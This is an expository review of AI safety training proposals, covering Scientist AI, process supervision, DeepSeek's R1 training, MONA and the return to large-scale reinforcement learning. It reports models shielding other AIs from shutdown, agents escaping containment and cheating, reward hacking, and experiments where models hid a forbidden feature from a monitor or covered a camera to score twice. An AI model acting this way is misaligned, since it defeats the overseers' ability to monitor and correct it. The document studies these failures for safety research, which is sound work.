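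In this design, the developer writes the goal in English instead of expressing it as a reward. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought this would also help an agent tell ends from means. They cited an experiment in which an RL agent learned to open chests with keys when keys were scarce. When it was then given many keys and few chests, it collected keys for their own sake. A language agent told to open chests should not make this mistake, and people could read its plans to see why it acted.

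Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini started from an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who multiplied four probabilities, $0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95$, to get a risk of about 10 percent that people would catastrophically lose control of AGI if someone built it. They judged that language agents should cut this risk by about a factor of ten, which would happen if, for example, the first three probabilities fell to 0.15, 0.5 and 0.15. The size of the cut depends on judgement and on the assumption that the written goals govern what the agent does. The network that processes those goals still determines the agent's actions, and if a laboratory trains it with RL to complete whole tasks, the old problems with rewards can return. Laboratories built language agents on a large scale, but they also trained the underlying models with RL.

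In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano had already doubted that predictors would be safer than equally useful models trained with RLHF. He suspected that any difference was small, though he called the question complicated and wanted experiments. The condition of equal usefulness is important because labelers preferred InstructGPT even to a much larger GPT-3. A laboratory that gave up RLHF might therefore need a far bigger predictor to make an equally useful product, and the bigger model would bring its own risks.

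Christiano also called it "unrealistic and deeply unstable" to count on nobody thinking of RLHF, and added that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, making progress more abrupt when they caught up. This is a strong reply to anyone who hoped to keep the method out of use by not developing it, but a weaker one to proposals for a public agreement not to use RL, which wouldn't depend on people being unaware of the method. His comparison was also about RLHF, which gives a single reward for each response, so it does not show that RL on long tasks is equally harmless. Long-task RL was the main worry of those who protested when OpenAI released o1 in 2024.

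### How Scientist AI would learn

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award in 2018, distrusts text prediction as well as RL. In an April 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argued that a model that imitates human writing also picks up human drives such as self-preservation. He pointed to experiments in which models protected other AIs from shutdown by disobeying instructions. Doing so has no obvious link to earning reward, but people often protect others like themselves. In his view, RL then adds reward hacking and instrumental goals. After AI agents escaped containment or cheated on tasks in several 2026 incidents, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* again traced the behaviour to both stages of training.

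Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a replacement called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part generates theories to explain data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The system has no goals and takes no actions. Its designers want it to help human scientists, check the actions of other AIs, and eventually help researchers build more intelligent systems safely.

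Training would start from much the same text laboratories use now, with labels added. Most of it would be labelled as what Bengio calls communication acts, in the form "this person wrote X on this date". A much smaller set, such as measurements, proved theorems and the outputs of programs, would be labelled as facts. The model would then learn to predict which statements are true, whereas today's models learn to predict the next token. To explain why someone wrote X, it would have to estimate both whether X is true and why a person might say it. For example, if many people write that the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they share a false belief.

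The target is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probability that a perfect reasoner would assign to a statement after seeing all the data. For example, such a reasoner might give a new remedy a 10 percent chance of working and then read an advertisement that praises it. If sellers write such advertisements for 90 percent of remedies that work and 80 percent of those that don't, the chance rises only to 11 percent. A text predictor continuing the advertisement would keep praising the remedy. If the reasoner then learns that the remedy succeeded in a trial, and such trials succeed for 80 percent of remedies that work and 5 percent of those that don't, the chance rises to 67 percent.

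The safety argument also depends on a rule that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call consequence-invariance in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Developers must never choose one version of the model over another because of what happens when people act on its answers. This rules out RLHF, rewards for completing tasks, and even choosing between saved versions of a model by how well they performed after release. The model may still predict the consequences of its own answers, as long as training does not favour any of those consequences.

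The formal definition requires training to run the same way when futures that the system's starting assumptions treat as equally likely are swapped. The paper illustrates this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, with odds that depend partly on the published prediction. A predictor that satisfies the rule cannot push the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to push equally hard towards −5 in the mirror-image case. However, the rule does not stop the predictor from pushing the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

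Separate code would decide whether to release each answer. It would use the predictor to estimate how much the answer raises the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and withhold the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. An answer that raises a harm's probability from 1 to 2 percent increases its log-odds by about 0.70, so the code would withhold it if the threshold were 0.5.

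### What the safety proof covers

In 2025 Bengio and his colleagues argued that Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computing brings the model closer to it. But real training stops before it reaches that solution. The 2026 paper therefore asks how likely an imperfect predictor is to be dangerous, meaning that it would raise the risk of a chosen harm above a set limit despite the check on its answers. The main theorem gives an upper bound:

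$$P(\text{dangerous}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

If all the predictors that random starting settings could produce are grouped by the overall size of their errors, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply the share within a group. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

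The proof is short, and the safety claim depends on both numbers being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which training does not encourage. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To severely harm 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If each misjudgement had an independent probability of 1 percent, the probability of all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$.

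They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume independence. A neural network uses the same settings for every question, so its errors often have a common cause. If one predictor in a hundred had a single blind spot, such as a failure to notice slow manipulation, that produced all 10,000 misjudgements, the probability would be 1 percent. The real value of $R_{\text{shell}}$ could be anywhere between these extremes. Nobody can compute it directly, and experiments could show that it is too large but could not by themselves prove that it is small.

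The paper has other large gaps. It gives requirements for labelling text but no complete method for doing it, and it does not fully solve the problem of a network whose internal beliefs never appear in its stated explanations. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build the system, also acknowledges in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. The critique *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* expects the system to have the same alignment failures as agents, and doubts that the method would work in practice or in theory.

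Experiments have barely begun to settle this. One experiment, which LawZero lists among its research, used ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models identified the sentence correctly, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use one of these kinds of disturbance in training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. The result supports Bengio's worries about current models, but the experiment did not test his alternative.

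Bengio has moved closer to agents. He told 80,000 Hours that companies and customers want them, and that he is working on one built from the predictor. A program would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal without breaking a safety goal, then choose an action based on those estimates. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that critics had once attacked the plan because a predictor would be so easy to turn into an agent. Bengio hopes to keep the safety properties, partly by having the system refuse questions when its confidence in its own estimate is low. Branwen had predicted in 2016 that demand would push tools toward becoming agents, and it has now influenced Bengio, who had chosen a non-agent design for safety.

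### LawZero in 2026

LawZero launched in June 2025, as Booth (2025) reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*. It started with US$30 million, and its funding had passed US$35 million by the time of a grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. The chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026, as LawZero (2026) announced. That September, Canada and Germany made the largest commitment, promising up to C$300 million that will help pay for a Berlin office and for computing capacity in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

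LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). The first will be a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's action would cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. A guardrail can be useful without matching the strongest models at everything, but replacing those models is a much larger project. A Scientist AI at the frontier would cost billions of dollars, according to Wiblin's interview notes.

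No leading laboratory has adopted the method. Wiblin asked why companies were not investing in Scientist AI if it might be more capable as well as more honest. Bengio replied that companies did not really understand it, because he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept them focused on small improvements to their current methods. He published the mathematics in July 2026, so his first explanation will become less convincing if companies still show no interest.

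### Wrong, unproven or too costly?

All these proposals except Scientist AI appeared before o1, early enough to influence the return to RL. Bengio's Scientist AI paper appeared in 2025, five months after o1's preview, so it could only have persuaded laboratories to change course again. The proposals fail the test of stated reasons because OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic have cited capability, scale and the value of human feedback as the reasons for their main training methods, and none has credited tool AI, assistance games or the case for pure predictors.

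Commercial incentives explain much of the pattern. Laboratories use the parts of these designs that also improve their products. They learn rewards from people, add software for planning and memory to language models, and use monitors to check what agents do. They have not accepted restrictions that would reduce sales or capability, such as requiring a person to approve each step or giving up RL. They would probably have built the parts they adopted anyway, because customers wanted them.

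The proposals failed for different reasons. Karnofsky may have been right that tools are safer, but anyone who expected them to remain tools underestimated the demand for agents. Drexler's separate services lost ground to general models for technical reasons. Russell's argument works when the machine has a good model of the person, but nobody has shown how to guarantee one. The case for pure predictors did not settle how dangerous a predictor would be if it were as useful as a model trained with RL, and laboratories added RL before anyone had measured the difference in danger.

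Scientist AI is mostly unproven, partly because testing it is expensive. Showing that it can match the strongest models would cost billions of dollars, and the companies with that much money would risk falling behind if they diverted it from methods that already work. Wiblin suggested that a company already behind its competitors might take the risk, and Bengio found this plausible, but neither named such a company. Even a successful guardrail in 2027 would not show that the same training can produce a frontier model.

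## Rewarding reasoning steps or final answers, 2022–2025

Tool AI, assistance games and Scientist AI would each have required laboratories to rebuild their systems around a new design. With process supervision, a laboratory could keep its language model and its reinforcement learning and change only what it rewarded, from correct final answers to sound reasoning steps. Safety researchers favoured process supervision, and two leading laboratories compared it with rewarding final answers and published the scores.

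### Two ways to grade a solution

Suppose a baker makes 5 trays of 12 rolls, throws away 10 burnt ones and packs the rest in bags of 5. The correct steps give 60 rolls, then 50, then 10 bags. A model might write this instead:

| Step | What the model writes | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 12 = 50 rolls | No, it is 60 |
| 2 | None are burnt, so 50 rolls are left | No, 10 are burnt |
| 3 | 50 ÷ 5 = 10 bags | Yes, given 50 rolls |

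The two mistakes cancel, so the final answer, 10, is correct. Outcome-based RL compares only that answer with the answer key, so the solution earns the full reward of 1. Training then makes the whole solution more likely, including the mistakes.

Process supervision grades the steps. As in RLHF, people label only a sample, and a reward model learns from their labels. If $p_t$ is the probability it gives that step $t$ is right, one way to score the whole solution is to multiply:

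$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3$$

With probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the baker solution scores 0.018. A solution whose three steps get 0.95 each scores 0.86.

A short program can check a final answer, but it usually can't check whether a sentence of reasoning is sound. Grading steps therefore tends to require a second trained model, and the model being trained may learn to exploit that grader's errors.

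### Ought's argument

The best-known safety case for grading steps came in April 2022 from Ought, a nonprofit that was building AI tools for research. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) points out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. With a system trained on outcomes, people have only its record to go on. Training rewards such a system for whatever makes the measured result look good, and a capable enough one might find it easier to compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution than to do the job. Ought argued that these tactics should earn no reward if people reward only steps whose purpose they understand, and it called this "safety by construction".

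A second argument for rewarding reasoning steps was about usefulness. Nobody can train a system on the outcomes of thirty-year forecasts or new government policies, because the outcomes arrive too late, but people can still judge whether the reasoning is good.

Ought was not confident that developers would favor rewarding reasoning steps over final answers. A developer can almost always improve a score by training every part of a system directly on it, and systems trained this way had already beaten more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. Ought also thought that DeepMind and OpenAI were better equipped to run reinforcement learning on outcomes than to collect feedback on steps.

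The idea was older than the essay. Karnofsky, who had argued for tool AI in 2012, later wrote about the idea and said he got it mainly from Christiano, according to the forum post *Thoughts on process based supervision*. Ought thanked Christiano and Jonathan Uesato for discussions. Seven months later, Uesato and his colleagues at DeepMind published an experiment.

### DeepMind's test on school mathematics

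In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on 7,118 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset and tested it on another 1,319. For the process-based approach, the model imitated written human solutions, or learned from a reward model trained on 9,856 step labels. Annotators produced these labels by marking the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

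The team measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with a correct answer contained at least one bad step. It cared about the second rate for safety reasons, because an answer key can catch wrong answers but not bad reasoning that leads to a right one.

| Training method | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Bad steps behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
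| RL on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| RL on final answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then RL on an outcome-trained reward model | The same reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then RL on a step-trained reward model | The same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

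Outcome feedback and imitation led to similar final-answer accuracy, but outcome feedback needed only one to four tokens of labelling per problem, while imitation needed hundreds. However, the model that learned only from final answers made more errors in its reasoning steps. One of its solutions included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right number of face masks. The step-error figures are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8 percent figure would be 7.9 percent if both raters had to object, and 31.7 percent if one objection was enough.

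Surprisingly, the last two rows show that a reward model trained only on whether solutions ended in correct answers did about as well as one trained on step labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77 percent. Uesato and his co-authors suspected that recognizing a good step was easier for the model than working out the answer.

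Uesato and colleagues warned against concluding from that result that step labels are unnecessary, because bad steps usually lead to bad answers in mathematics, but bad behaviour in other settings can earn a higher reward. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get better satisfaction ratings. If people rate each action when the assistant takes it, a later change in the users' preferences can't raise the reward for the action that caused it.

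### OpenAI's larger test

In May 2023 a team at OpenAI that included Hunter Lightman, Karl Cobbe, Leike and Sutskever reported an experiment on MATH, a set of harder, competition-style problems. The team collected 800,000 step labels, about eighty times as many as DeepMind had used. A language model wrote many solutions to each test problem, and a reward model picked the one it rated highest. The reward model trained on steps picked correctly 78 percent of the time, compared with about 72 percent for one trained on outcomes. The gap grew as the language model wrote more solutions per problem.

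OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that process supervision, which trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse, also performed better in mathematics than rewarding only final answers. OpenAI presented this as good news for safety. The method had a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer approach improved performance, and this "could increase the adoption of process supervision". OpenAI added that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

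The experiment also used the reward models only to rank finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, a limit that became important later. Ranking is a fair test of which reward model is more accurate, but a weaker test of which would work better for training, because in RL the model being trained has thousands of rounds in which to adapt to the reward model and exploit its flaws.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

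In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained the experimental version, R1-Zero, with RL directly after pretraining, without first training it to imitate human-written reasoning.

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model wrote 16 solutions, and simple rules gave each solution a reward. Part of the reward was for accuracy. In mathematics a program compared the boxed answer with the key, and in programming a compiler ran the code on prepared test cases. The other part was for putting the reasoning between the required markers. GRPO then compared each solution with the rest of its group:

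$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for solution $i$, and its advantage $A_i$ determines how strongly training makes that solution more or less likely. Ignoring the format reward, suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing about accuracy from that question.

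The older PPO algorithm normally needs a second network, often as large as the first, to estimate how much reward a half-finished solution will receive. GRPO saves memory and computing by using the group to set its baseline instead. It also limits how much one update can change the model and, like RLHF, includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model. GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole solution, so it would push the model equally towards all three steps of the baker solution above.

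DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for high-school students. The model's score rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent after about 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised the score to 86.7 percent. The reinforcement learning run cost roughly $202,000 at chip rental prices, not counting the cost of the pretrained model.

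Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent during training, although nobody had shown the model how to check its work. The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the released R1, DeepSeek therefore added some readable examples and a reward for staying in one language. In its test on a smaller model, this reward slightly reduced performance.

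### Why DeepSeek rejected step-level judges

DeepSeek had tried step-level reward models and lists them among its unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons. Individual steps are hard to define in general reasoning. They are also hard to grade, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. And developers have to keep retraining a learned reward model, because the model being trained "inevitably" learns to exploit it. *DeepSeek-R1* does say that step-level reward models are good at ranking finished answers, which is what OpenAI had used them for in 2023. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI found that reward models trained to judge steps worked better than ones trained to judge outcomes, while DeepSeek preferred to use no learned reward model where a program could check the answer.

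DeepSeek's evidence on reward hacking is too weak to support the word "inevitably". In the paper's clearest example, a model trained with a reward model for helpfulness earned rising scores while getting worse at programming contests. That reward model rated answers to general questions, not steps in a proof. DeepSeek also says that its failures do not prove that rewarding reasoning steps can't work.

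Later researchers agree with the general point. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step-level rewards can exploit flaws in the judge without reasoning any better, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned judges of steps reintroduce the weakness that automatic answer-checking had removed. Both research teams propose a replacement, so they have some reason to emphasize the problem. Both keep step-level feedback, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes checking steps with programs where possible.

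Safety researchers had raised reward hacking as an objection to reward maximizers, and DeepSeek raised it against rewarding reasoning steps, the method many of those researchers preferred. DeepSeek was worried that a model would waste training on fooling its judge, while Ought was worried that a model would reach a good result by means nobody would approve. Checking final answers against a key does not address Ought's worry.

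Ought and DeepSeek also disagreed about whether human approval is an advantage. DeepSeek skipped human examples for R1-Zero because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit the model, and it hoped for better, "non-human-like" ones. Ought saw reasoning that people don't recognize as the danger. DeepSeek's approach worked on contest problems with checkable answers, but that success has little bearing on tasks where a bad method can produce a good-looking result.

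### What is known about o1

When OpenAI released o1-preview, four months before R1, it said that the model's results improved with more RL and with more time spent thinking. It did not publish the reward, so outsiders do not know whether training graded individual reasoning steps, checked final answers against a key, or did both. Lightman later worked on o1, so OpenAI had the expertise for process supervision, but that is only weak evidence that o1's training used it.

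R1 solved 79.8 percent of the 2024 examination and o1 solved 79.2 percent, so a laboratory could match o1 on this kind of problem without step-level rewards. However, DeepSeek's pretraining data included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and R1 might have learned some of its reasoning from them. To check this, DeepSeek applied its method to a small model that another company had released before o1 existed. That model's score rose to 22.3 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Outcome-based RL evidently works without o1's reasoning to copy, at least on a small scale.

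### MONA and the problem of looking ahead

Also in January 2025, a safety team at Google DeepMind published a more radical version of process supervision in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). *MONA* pointed out that grading each step is not enough if RL then adds the grades together. An early step still gets credit for whatever it makes possible later, so a model can learn to set up a trick in one step and be rewarded for it in a later one.

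Under ordinary RL, the training objective for an action is its own reward plus all the discounted rewards that follow. Under MONA it is only

$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)$$

where $s$ is the current situation, $a$ is the action, $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes that judgement without seeing what actually happens. The model can still carry out long plans, but only plans that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

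In the first experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they were thorough. In an invented example, thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and the program then earns 0.5 for passing half of the thorough tests or 1 for passing all of the trivial ones. Ordinary RL uses the totals, 1.4 and 1.9, and so favours trivial tests. MONA uses only the 0.9 when training the model to write tests, so the model gains nothing by writing trivial ones. The real results followed this pattern. Ordinary RL got higher measured rewards, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

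The second experiment was about hidden reasoning. The model had to summarize a loan application, then approve or reject the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. Under ordinary RL, the model stopped triggering the monitor but still scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions.

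The third experiment used a small grid world in which an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole. With a long enough horizon, the agent learned to cover the camera with one block so it could score twice. The fully short-sighted agent did not learn to do this.

MONA rules out any good strategy that the overseer cannot recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues doubted that it could have found AlphaGo's most famous move, which at first looked like a blunder to experts. MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit into one step, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers. The researchers advised against using it on the systems of 2025, whose hacks developers could still catch and patch, and proposed it for much stronger systems.

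The quality of the approval also matters a great deal. When Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, repeated the grid-world experiment, the agent behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time with ideal approval but only 11.9 percent with approval from a learned model. In a forum post also titled *MONA*, the DeepMind team rules out grading steps by their eventual outcomes. Its loan experiment shows why, since the model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries when approval came from letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and looking at the result. Yet for agents that browse or write software, estimating a step's value from its eventual outcome is one of the main ways researchers avoid the cost of human labels. Such labels may improve performance, but they lose most of the safety benefit.

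### A safer method while it was free

Ought's essay came before both experiments and before o1 and R1, and the researchers who ran the experiments gave safety as one of their reasons at the time. There is also a personal link through Uesato. The safety argument very probably affected what DeepMind chose to measure, since someone who wants only correct answers has little reason to pay people to look for bad steps behind them. It also gave OpenAI a reason to release its 800,000 labels. Both laboratories also wanted models that were better at mathematics, so some version of this research would likely have happened without the safety argument.

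There is much less evidence that safety arguments have influenced how laboratories train their strongest models. OpenAI promoted process supervision when it seemed not to reduce performance, so its support doesn't show how much performance it would have given up for the safety benefit. When DeepSeek found a drawback, it dropped the method. The safety section of its paper deals with misuse, such as requests for help with explosives, and not with what kind of reasoning the rewards encourage. DeepSeek came closest to trading performance for legible reasoning with its language reward, which it justified by readers' preferences.

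In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026), two of MONA's inventors, write that their team now focuses more on "landing things in production", but MONA does not appear to have been used in frontier training, at least publicly. Step-level rewards are harder to rule out because the leading laboratories disclose so little about their training methods. If OpenAI did use step-level rewards in o1, the safety argument may have influenced the return to RL more than the published record shows.

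## The return to large-scale reinforcement learning, 2023–2026

The research behind OpenAI's o1 had begun more than a year before the model's release. In his September 2026 essay, Pachocki recalls that he and Szymon Sidor spent the night at the office when OpenAI's RLSlow project gave its first convincing results, in mid-2023. He writes that they were thinking less about benchmarks or products than about the prospect of machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves", and how to alert people to it. Both men had worked on the Dota 2 agents, so the return to reinforcement learning (RL) was partly the work of people who had scaled it before.

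Pachocki does not describe any discussion that night of whether to stop. He was also calling for slowdowns across the industry when he wrote the essay, which gave him a reason to remember being worried. Noam Brown, who had built AI systems for poker and the board game Diplomacy, was more hopeful in July 2023, when he announced that he was joining OpenAI to make such methods general. He noted how much AlphaGo had gained from thinking before each move, and hoped for language models a thousand times better than GPT-4. After o1 came out, Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* called the combination of language models with AlphaGo-style RL "a holy grail for many leading AI labs". Sequoia, an investment firm, had an interest in promoting AI, but the description fits what Hassabis said in June 2023 about his plans for Gemini.

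### o1, o3 and the other laboratories

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it mostly reported scores. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems and o1 solved 74 percent, with one attempt at each. In programming contests, GPT-4o did better than 11 percent of human competitors and o1 did better than 89 percent. OpenAI acknowledged that the gains were uneven, since people who compared answers on some writing tasks did not prefer o1.

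Two charts in the announcement mattered more for what followed. They showed o1's score on the mathematics examination rising steadily with the amount of RL and with the time the model spent thinking, when computing power was on a logarithmic scale. Roughly,

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} C$$

where $C$ is the computing power and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the test. If $b$ were 10 percentage points, going from 40 to 70 percent would take a thousand times as much computing. That sounds like a poor bargain, but it is predictable, and predictable gains were what had persuaded OpenAI to scale up GPT-3.

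OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it the following April. On the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a version of its predecessor, o1, with extra training in programming scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. It reached the gold-medal range only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem. OpenAI reported in a 2025 paper that o3 scored about 395 on the same contest, well within the gold range, under the original limit and with a simpler method of choosing submissions.

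Rivals soon released their own reasoning models. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in December 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In February, xAI added a reasoning mode to Grok 3 and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By then, five companies had released reasoning models within six months.

AI companies may not have invested equally in large-scale RL at first. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch notes that this roughly coincides with the turn to RL, though its estimated turning point falls five months before anyone could use o1. A later entry on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes by a pseudonymous AI writer, looks at each company separately and finds that the 2024 speed-up was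 almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that this was the same gain from large-scale reasoning RL, arriving about a year later. The data are sparse, however, and Anthropic's speed-up could instead have come from coding agents that helped its own researchers.

### How much computing RL uses

Laboratories have disclosed only scattered figures for RL, and these don't all measure the same thing.

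| Release | Model | What its developer disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1-Zero | RL cost $202,000, against about $5.6 million to train the base model |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | About ten times the training compute of o1 |
| July 2025 | xAI Grok 4 | About as much compute for RL as for pretraining |
| Early 2026 | Cursor Composer 1.5 | More compute for RL than for pretraining the base model |

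The share went from under 4 percent at DeepSeek to more than half at Cursor in about a year, but these are different companies with different budgets. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used 20 times as much RL as for its previous model on the same pretrained base, according to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) by the consultancy Digital Applied. Digital Applied concludes that training after pretraining now uses more computing than pretraining at the frontier laboratories generally. Cursor's figure doesn't establish that, because it doesn't cover the budgets of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

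RL could grow so fast because it started so small. If pretraining uses 100 units of compute and RL uses 1, ten times as much RL raises the total only from 101 to 110. Another factor of ten raises it to 200, and a third raises it to 1,100. The third step adds far more compute than the first two, so growth of this kind has to slow down once RL uses about as much compute as pretraining. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* also notes that RL started small, and dates the new trend to late 2024, when the growth of pretraining had stalled.

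Models also learn slowly from RL relative to the computing it uses. In pretraining, a model learns from every token of text. When the RL reward only records whether the final answer was right, a whole attempt gives at most one bit of information, and an attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens. The essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* makes this criticism. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts part of it. When a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, longer thinking often costs less than more RL. But more RL can also let a model do tasks that it could not do with any amount of thinking, and Epoch expects that RL has become considerably more efficient since o1 and o3. Epoch adds that there is little public data on how RL scales.

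Public figures on how much computing goes to RL were still thin in late 2026. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to publish a snapshot of how it divides its computing. Kaplan (2026), its chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train and that outside estimates have usually been too high. Outsiders who overestimate the total are unlikely to be right about RL's share. The cost of RL has clearly risen, however. In a November 2026 lecture, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) compared the position of researchers outside the large companies to their position in early 2023, when pretraining was moving out of their reach.

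### The reasons the laboratories gave

Amodei explained the change in January 2025, in an essay about DeepSeek and export controls. From 2020 to 2023, he wrote, companies had mainly scaled pretraining, and in 2024 RL on chains of thought became a new focus because it greatly improved results in mathematics, programming contests and similar tasks with objective measures. Every company was still spending little on it. Raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and he expected companies to move quickly to hundreds of millions and then billions. He presented this as a fact about the industry and drew conclusions about trade policy, but did not suggest that the method itself was a reason to hold back.

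The limits of pretraining were a second reason. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI in May 2024, told a machine-learning conference that December that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but the supply of internet data does not. When OpenAI announced o1, it said more cautiously that the constraints on scaling RL "differ substantially" from those on pretraining.

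Figures that OpenAI released two years later suggest that the slowdown was real. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed how well 13 of the company's models predicted a fixed set of its own code. The average loss per token fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability that a model gave to the true next token rose by about 2 percent a year. Since February 2026 the loss has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, which corresponds to about 17 percent. A laboratory deciding where to invest in 2024 would therefore have seen slow progress in pretraining and fast progress in RL. The slowdown was temporary, but the laboratories kept their RL when pretraining picked up again, so by then they wanted it for other reasons.

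OpenAI also used RL to train agents. In February 2025 it introduced deep research, which browses the web for up to half an hour and writes a report, and said it had trained the system with RL on tasks that required browsing. It trained o3 in a similar way to decide when to search, run code or examine an image. A model that only imitates text has few examples of such work to learn from, since people rarely write down every click and dead end, whereas RL lets it learn from its own attempts. By April 2026 Pachocki was discussing how to extend RL from easily checked problems to longer tasks, in an interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk (*OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*).

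Amodei explained the strategy more fully in his 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that performance on many kinds of RL task rises with the logarithm of training, as it does on mathematics contests. He compared the state of RL to that of the early GPT models. GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of books, did not generalize well, but GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the web, did. He expected RL training to broaden in the same way, from contests to programming to many other tasks, until the models could handle tasks they had not been trained on. His earlier document on scaling had likewise listed an RL reward, alongside text prediction, as an objective that could keep scaling.

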